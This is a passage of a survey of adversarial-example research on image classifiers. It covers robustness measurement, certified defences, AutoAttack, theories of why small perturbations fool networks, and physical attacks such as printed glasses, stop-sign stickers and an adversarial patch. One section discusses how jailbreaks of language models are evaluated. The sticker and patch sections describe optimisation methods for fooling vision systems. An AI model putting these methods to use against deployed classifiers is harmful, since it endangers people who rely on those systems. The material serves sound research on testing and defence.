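The robustness score also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose the second attack breaks 300 images, 180 of which the first also broke. The second attack alone would give a score of 60%. A designer who reports the lower of the two scores will report the first attack's 55%, although only 43% of images withstand both attacks. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it.

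Two attacks can break many of the same images while each also breaks some that the other misses. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for 500 steps each on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes limited to 8/255. Both attacks broke the same 54.71% of the test images. PGD alone broke another 1.84%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack alone broke a different 1.57%. Each attack failed on more than 43% of the images, and 41.88% survived both.

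Running a single attack with more steps and more starting points also lowers the measured accuracy. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a stated size can change the label a network gives a particular image. Certificates therefore provide a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack. Exact proofs are feasible only for fairly small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced a method that works for networks of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs.

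The method builds a new, "smoothed" classifier from an ordinary one. To label a picture, it adds random noise to every pixel value, asks the ordinary classifier for a label, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If p₁ is the probability of the most common label under this noise and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

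R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28, and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the ordinary classifier says "pig" for 90% of the noisy copies and "airliner" for the other 10%, then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If it says "pig" for 99%, R rises to 1.16.

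The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, with 90% of the cloud on the "pig" side of the classifier's boundary. An attacker who shifts the picture shifts the whole cloud. The shift does the most damage if the boundary is flat and at a right angle to the shift. Even then, the cloud has to move 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, before half of it crosses. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the ordinary classifier.

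This guarantee covers every attack within the certified L2 distance, including attacks nobody has invented. It means that the label will not change, though the label may still be wrong. It also depends on estimates of p₁ and p₂, since nobody can try every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while labelling one with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

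These were their best results on ImageNet for each radius:

| L2 radius | Correct and certified | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls. The radii are also small. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 4/255, the usual L∞ limit for ImageNet, gives an L2 distance of about 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over the photograph changes each value by about a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

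A certificate gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. If a certificate had covered 250 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, the true robust accuracy would lie between 25% and 43%. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe the gap between the two kinds of bound as significant in practice. Published robust accuracy scores therefore nearly always come from attacks, and are upper bounds.

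### A standard attack and a public league table

If every team picks its own attack, a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak test. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to address this. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on the ratio of two gaps between logits, which stays the same if every logit is multiplied by 100. The third attack searches for the nearest boundary between labels. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Durgule (2026) recalls in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower under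 AutoAttack.

The same year, Croce and several colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed limits. It generally excludes models that have zero gradients, give random answers, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. These exclusions cover the three kinds of obfuscated gradients almost exactly. Croce and Hein's approach can coexist with the view that adaptive attacks need human judgement, because a fixed test is fairly trustworthy for models similar to those it was built for but is only a starting point for a new kind of defence. RobustBench also records lower scores when someone finds a better attack on a listed model.

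Other diagnostics are poor substitutes for measuring robust accuracy. Durgule trained small networks on pictures of clothing and recorded how the loss and the gradient's direction changed during PGD attacks. The curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. In this small test, then, a smooth attack was not evidence that the network was robust.

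### A fault in the usual objective

PGD on its own remains a common test, but Liu and colleagues found a fault in its objective. PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which means making the correct label as improbable as possible. An attack succeeds only if some other label becomes more probable than the correct one, and minimising the correct label's probability does not always achieve this.

In one example, PGD lowered the correct label's probability to 30.25%, but the classifier still got the picture right because the remaining probability was spread over nine other labels, none above 20.24%. Another perturbation of the same picture fooled the classifier by giving a single wrong label 57.45%, although the correct label kept 34.74%. By PGD's measure, the failed attempt was better because it left the correct label with a lower probability.

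Against one adversarially trained network, PGD failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images on which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that first lowers the probability of the correct label, then lowers those of the runner-up labels one after another, so that the probability concentrates on a single wrong label. Their attack failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

The fault can also distort comparisons between defences. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. When tested with PGD, it appeared to protect 8.1 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test images than plain adversarial training. Under the new attack, its lead fell to 4.4 points, so about half of the apparent improvement had come from the way it was tested.

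The idea behind the fix is not entirely new. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack already compared the target label's score with the highest score among the other labels. AutoAttack also includes a loss of that type, and Liu and colleagues report that their attack performs about as well as AutoAttack. But the two attacks together do better than either alone, so even robustness scores measured with AutoAttack are somewhat too high.

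### How robust are the best classifiers?

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how the robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images. Their best model reached 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and had an ordinary accuracy of about 94%. Later that year, Sajjad Amini and colleagues reported 75% on CIFAR-10 with MeanSparse, a method that modifies an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 62%, with an ordinary accuracy of about 79%. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the network's internal values, which can also flatten gradients, so its lead of one or two points on CIFAR-10 is less certain than the overall level of the scores. Newer models may have passed these 2024 scores.

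Since 2017, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% to about 75%, even though the newer figure comes from a harder test. Adversarially trained models' accuracy on unaltered images has risen from 87.3% to about 94%. Still, an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range can make one of the best models misclassify a quarter of the images, which are tiny and fall into ten simple classes.

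More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues projected from their measurements that robust accuracy will climb slowly and level off at around 90%. They also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. In pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes what the picture shows, so the original label becomes wrong. A model could get a perfect score only by giving those wrong labels. The realistic target on this test is about 90%, and the best models of 2024 were some 15 points short of it.

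### Is the field making progress?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a much bleaker view, arguing that robustness to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The field has since moved on to large language models, where they consider the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They first circulated the argument in 2025. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had led much of the work on breaking defences.

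The main example Rando and colleagues give is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. With images, an attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the perturbation is within the limit, and a program can check both. "Harmful" text has no such definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge, which can be wrong or be fooled itself. The perturbation has no natural limit either, since a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the prompt looked like. Text also comes in separate units instead of continuous values, which makes gradients much less useful for finding attacks. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do. Many leading models are also available only through a company's servers, where they may change without notice, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

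Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, and added that a useful check on attacks against image classifiers does not work for language models. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models already have no limit, and in 2025 they still often failed against models with no special defence. A failed attack is therefore even weaker evidence that a defence works for language models than it is for image classifiers.

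A good counterargument is that the problems may look harder because the field has become more ambitious, and Rando and colleagues set out much of this argument themselves. Small perturbations were always a simplified stand-in for real attacks. Researchers could have chosen an equally well-defined problem for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they mostly preferred to work on real attacks.

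Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers in one respect. A classifier has to label cats as "cat" without giving that label to anything else, whereas a language model can just never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent ones. They also compare methods that look for warning signs inside a language model with the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

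The most persuasive objection is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Newer language models are harder to attack than older ones, and companies add filters that stop many attempts. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but reply that it improves the average case and has barely changed the worst case. Which of these matters depends on the harm. A spam filter that stops 99% of attempts works well, but a 1% failure rate is alarming if the attacker can keep trying and one success could help someone build a weapon.

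For image classifiers, "largely unsolved" is a fair description of the worst case, but it understates a gain of almost 30 points on a test where even people would not reach 100%. The argument about measurement is stronger. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study came with evidence that they worked, but stronger attacks on the same models, within agreed limits, showed that the evidence was wrong. For language models, there are no agreed limits and often no fixed model to attack. Rando and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in their papers whether they are demonstrating a real danger or trying to advance the science. Demonstrating a danger can be valuable even if "harm" is hard to define. For advancing the science, they recommend small, formal problems like the one that image researchers have not yet solved.

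## 2018 to 2026: Why such small changes suffice

The linearity argument of 2014 did not explain why training produces classifiers that such small changes can fool. Researchers have since proposed explanations based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, patterns in the training images that people miss, the way networks store information, and the huge range of images that a network accepts as examples of a class. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

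### In high dimensions, most points lie near a boundary

A picture with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. A simple classifier might label a picture "dark" if its average value is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. If every value is random, the L2 distance from a picture to the boundary is typically about 0.29, however many values there are. But the typical distance between two random pictures grows with the number of values, and reaches about 158 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. So almost every random picture is very close to the boundary compared with the size of the cube.

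Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It also applies to regions with much more complicated shapes, which leads to the following argument:

1. With several labels, the region for any one of them usually fills less than half of the cube, so the rest of the cube fills more than half.
2. At most a share exp(−πε²) of the points in the cube lie further than ε from a set that fills at least half of it. For ε = 2, that is about 3.5 points in a million.
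3. An attacker can therefore push almost any point out of its region with a perturbation of L2 length 2. Spread evenly over the photograph, this changes each value by about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an image file.
4. Real pictures are not random points. But if the pictures of a class are nowhere more than U times as dense as evenly spread points, at most a share U × exp(−πε²) of them are safe.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that even a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary pictures must have adversarial examples if U stays bounded as pictures get larger.

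### Real pictures are packed too tightly for the proof

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images sorted by the program that made them. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned it with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculated its volume. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class took up as much space as a box with sides of 0.45 inside a cube with sides of 1. At 96 by 96 pixels, the equivalent side was 0.054. The volume is then practically zero, because it equals 0.054 raised to the power of 27,648, the number of dimensions.

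Pictures packed this tightly make U so large that the limit in step 4 exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit for them. The exact volumes are less certain than this conclusion. The box has no volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies per class. For the seeds, they made these from only 300 originals. At 96 by 96 pixels, there are barely more copies than dimensions, so the box is probably too narrow.

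Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can also exist when the classes are packed tightly enough, provided they lie far enough apart. Checking whether classes of real pictures lie far enough apart is generally intractable, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how attacks fared as resolution rose. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes and trained 192 networks on them, some with defences. For each collection and size, the table shows the perturbation at which 90% of attacks succeeded against the most robust network, converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

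| Pictures | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps of 255 | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At the higher resolution, the attacker could make the change to each value two to five times smaller, but the total L2 distance grew. For evenly spread points, the limit on that distance would be the same at every resolution, so the growth is another sign that real pictures behave differently.

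Training also made a large difference when the pictures and resolution stayed the same. On food pictures at 400 by 400 pixels, fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 took changes nearly six times as large as fooling one with ordinary training. Both networks have the same input space, so its geometry cannot fully explain why small changes suffice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to geometry, to the data or to the design of neural networks.

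The researchers also extended the theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. They showed that the extra perturbation length this requires should become negligible as pictures get larger. In their tests, however, a targeted perturbation still had to be about 1.9 times as long as an untargeted one at 64 by 64 pixels, and between 1.5 and 2 times as long at 400 by 400.

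### Patterns that predict the label but that people miss

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that small changes can fool classifiers because of patterns in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If some of these patterns are faint, an attacker can reverse them with small changes.

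Their definitions use two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over all pictures is above zero.
- It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each picture.
- It is non-robust if it is useful but not robust.

Suppose dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1. If a measure of ear shape averages 1 on dog images and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, it stays useful at 0.9. If a measure of some faint texture averages 0.3 on the same images and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2, which indicates a cat. Ordinary training favors ear shape only to the extent that it predicts the label better.

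To test whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on labels that looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly until the classifier gives that label.
3. Replace the picture's true label with the wrong one. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

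If perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. These were the results:

| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most demanding test. If the rule turns every "dog" into "horse", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs horses. It can only score well by relying on the faint patterns. The random-label result is slightly less conclusive, because Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations carried a little visible information about the new label, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy.

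In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable robustness.

This explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks that learn from similar pictures will pick up similar faint patterns. In a comparison of five network designs, those that learned more from the perturbed pictures were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

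### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations that contain no useful pattern. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule, using L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

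| | Ordinary PGD attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the perturbed pictures gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the label changed by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to label dogs "horses", as a person would have. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network relied on the visible content more often than on the faint patterns, so the strength of the original result depends on the kind and size of the perturbation.

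Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the pictures were labelled wrongly. A simple classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this task, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a perturbation of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so overfitting can cause the same weakness.

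Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes both adversarial examples that come from useful features and those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

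Another objection, discussed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the new network merely recovers the first network from its answers. The reply was that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can only be copying which features the first one used. This answers the objection well but doesn't explain what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

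### Storing more features than there are dimensions

In the superposition explanation, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's internal values, and the feature's strength is how far those values extend in that direction. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, which researchers call superposition, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature also slightly activates others.

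The overlaps do little harm on ordinary pictures because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "airliner" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises "airliner" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task where they could calculate the true label after any perturbation. When the network had as many internal values as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer internal values, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

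The task also reproduced the transfer of attacks between networks. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were unrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs had a strong common pattern of correlations, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. They then checked whether the overlaps between labels in that layer predicted an attack's side effects on labels other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two values for the ten classes, but that network was only 58.7% accurate on unaltered pictures. With ten values, the correlation was only 0.16 and accuracy was 89.3%. Overlap in that layer explains little about attacks on this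 more ordinary network, though overlaps in earlier layers might explain more. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition could be the primary cause. In small networks that represented 100 features with 20 internal values, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and they had to measure it indirectly, by training a second network to break ResNet18's internal values down into a few active features at a time. This worked better for robust versions of ResNet18 than for ordinary ones. That fits their explanation, but adversarial training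 could have made the internal values simpler for some other reason.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other studies of adversarial training, using different measures, have found different trends. The survey also notes that Stevinson's cleanest result came from giving the network more room, which changes other things besides the overlap.

### Exponential misalignment

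Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, return to geometry, but study the shape of what a network has learned rather than the space of pictures. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

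They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. Variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3 dimensions. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

| Network | Values per image | Dimensions of a class, for the network | Dimensions of natural images of a class |
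|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required images to match the text twice as strongly as natural photographs usually do. The images that passed still looked like noise, and the set of images matching a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom".

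They call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A class that fills nearly the whole space of images is close to every image, including photographs of other things, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it. If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have classes with fewer dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Random images were also further from the classes of the more robust networks.

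These results are less independent than they look. If a tiny change makes a network classify noise as a "cat", the samples remain almost as varied as the original noise, so the participation ratio stays close to its maximum. The ratio then largely reflects the fact that small changes are enough. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are usually only 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. Natural photographs are also only a small part of what people would accept as a cat, which includes drawings and noisy pictures.

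### Do robust classifiers see categories as people do?

Salvatore and colleagues found a few hints that robustness brings machine vision closer to human vision. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. In 2023, two other groups reported that images optimised to control adversarially trained networks also affected people's behaviour.

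In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on harder cases. They took four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

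Each classifier matched people's choices on 49% to 51% of its pictures, while the majority vote of other participants matched those choices on 85% to 87%. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because every answer agreed with exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers. But no classifier scored far above the others, as one with human-like categories would have.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these 17 classifiers agreed with people more often.

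This is consistent with the earlier hints, since two systems can share some sensitivities and still draw different boundaries between categories. Adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer the same within a small distance of natural pictures. The generated pictures lay beyond that distance, where the training doesn't directly teach the right label. The study covered only classifiers trained against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, so other kinds of robustness might produce more human-like categories.

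### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Non-robust features and superposition both predict transfer, so transfer is not evidence for one over the other. Both explanations could also be true, since a faint pattern in the data may be easy to exploit because of how the network stores it. An experiment could separate them by changing the storage and leaving the data alone. Reducing the overlap between stored features in a network of fixed size, without adversarial training, should make the network more robust if superposition is a main cause, but should make little difference if the problem is simply that the network relies on faint patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists this as an unresolved question.

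A similar experiment would test exponential misalignment by training a network directly to reduce the dimensions of its classes. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, so adversarial training may have lowered the dimensions and raised robust accuracy separately. If lowering the dimensions also made the network robust, that would be evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability, but if attacks still succeeded as easily, high dimension would be a symptom.

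A classifier that matched human robustness on large natural images would be the most informative result for the geometric argument, because it would show that high dimension does not make adversarial examples inevitable for real images. Continued failure to build one would be much weaker evidence for the argument, because the failure could equally be due to the training methods tried so far.

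## 2016 to 2026: Physical objects, commercial products and real attackers

In most of the image attacks described so far, the attacker chose every pixel value in the file given to the classifier. Someone who wants to fool a car or a security camera can only change an object in front of the lens. The distance, angle and light keep changing, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register very faint changes. The attacker can put stickers on a road sign but cannot control the background. Most attackers would also have to work without a copy of the model.

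### What survives a printer and a camera

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network by changing the pixels in an image of a face by an average of 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9, so they concluded that an attack this subtle would probably fail on a real face.

Some perturbations do survive, however. The same year, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3. They worked in ordinary indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the paper. They had full access to the network but did not adapt the perturbations for printing. The table shows the network's accuracy at an ε of 16, with 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack.

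| Attack | Altered pictures, as files | Altered pictures, photographed | Unaltered pictures, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked least well after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which this process destroys more easily. Smaller perturbations also survived less often. With the fast method, photographing undid 12.5% of the successful attacks at an ε of 16, but 61.1% at an ε of 2.

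They then tested some of the camera's effects separately on a computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the adversarial examples from the first two attacks in the table. This may be why a perturbation can survive a printing error larger than itself. If the printer makes a whole area darker, the pattern within that area remains. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more of the examples, including as many as 80% to 90% of those from the iterative methods.

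The iterative methods did worse on the pictures that seemed most promising. When Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures that the network had got wrong with at least 80% confidence, photographing undid 60% of the iterative gradient sign attacks, compared with 40% for random pictures. Carlini and Wagner had found that confident mistakes transfer better between networks, but they had let the perturbation grow to gain confidence. Kurakin and colleagues fixed the perturbation limit, ε, so the extra confidence had to come from finer patterns.

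### Glasses, stickers and a toaster

An attacker can also design the perturbation from the start to work through a camera. One method is to search for a single perturbation that works on average across many photographs of the object, taken from different positions or altered at random by a program. Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging against randomised defences.

Sharif's team also penalised colours that the printer could not produce. For each colour in the perturbation, they multiplied together its distances from all the printable colours. If a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 would get a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 would get 0.09, and pure white would get 0. Adding these penalties to the loss steers the search towards colours that will print correctly.

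Sharif's team used both methods to design eyeglass frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They had full access to the two networks they attacked, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In five of six tests, the network failed to recognise the wearer in at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, they had to use larger frames, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

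Passing as a particular person was harder. Four of six attempts worked in at least 87% of photographs, but the other two worked in about 16%. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, but in 48% when the system required at least 85% confidence.

Road signs are a harder target because a car sees them from changing distances and in uncontrolled light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

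λ · ‖M · δ‖ + (penalty for unprintable colours) + the average over many images of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target label)

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the attack does not alter the rest of the sign or the background. The function Tᵢ moves and rotates the stickers to match the sign's position in image i. The constant λ controls how heavily the attack penalizes larger changes. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the attack change the whole sign while favouring a few concentrated changes, which revealed the most vulnerable areas.

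The researchers tested stationary signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. To succeed, the attack had to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign with one chosen limit.

| Change to the stop sign | Success, stationary | Success, from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with faint changes | 100% | 100% |
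| Stickers forming graffiti words | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers, second classifier | 80% | 87.5% |

The last column counts video frames, not drives. The classifiers labelled unaltered signs correctly in the same tests, so the stickers caused the errors. But Eykholt and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, had full access to them, and cut the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped the images partly at random, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label only 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, though they still produced a wrong label of some kind at least 90% of the time.

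A car's camera images aren't already cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector, which finds objects in a whole scene and labels them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign. It notes that other researchers had tried the stop-sign stickers on leading detectors and failed to fool them. Eykholt's team later reported fooling a detector with an improved version of the stickers.

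Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to disguise the change. They designed a round sticker by placing it on many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and maximising the average probability of the label "toaster". An attacker can therefore use it without knowing what else will be in the scene. The network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, the sticker worked far better than a picture of a real toaster.

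Brown and colleagues explain that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may show several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They expected a detector to label the patch "toaster" but still recognise the banana. They give no success rate for printed patches. Another company's phone app was fooled only when the patch filled much of the picture.

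### Most of these changes are easy to see

The glasses, stickers and patch are adversarial examples, but they are much larger than the tiny changes of 2016. The glasses covered about 6% of the picture, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack typically changed about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph. Eykholt and colleagues relied on people mistaking their stickers for ordinary graffiti, and Brown and colleagues suggested that people might mistake the patch for art. Success with visible stickers is therefore not evidence that changes too small to see would fool the classifier in a moving car.

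In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), Xu, Szyller and colleagues came closer to the original attacks by making the printer and camera part of the search. They printed a picture, photographed it, and gave the photograph to a ResNet-50 network. They calculated the gradient as if printing and photographing had changed nothing, adjusted the file and printed it again. This is the BPDA method that Athalye and colleagues had used to break defences. It works because brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens the same spot in the photograph, and PGD uses only the direction of each change.

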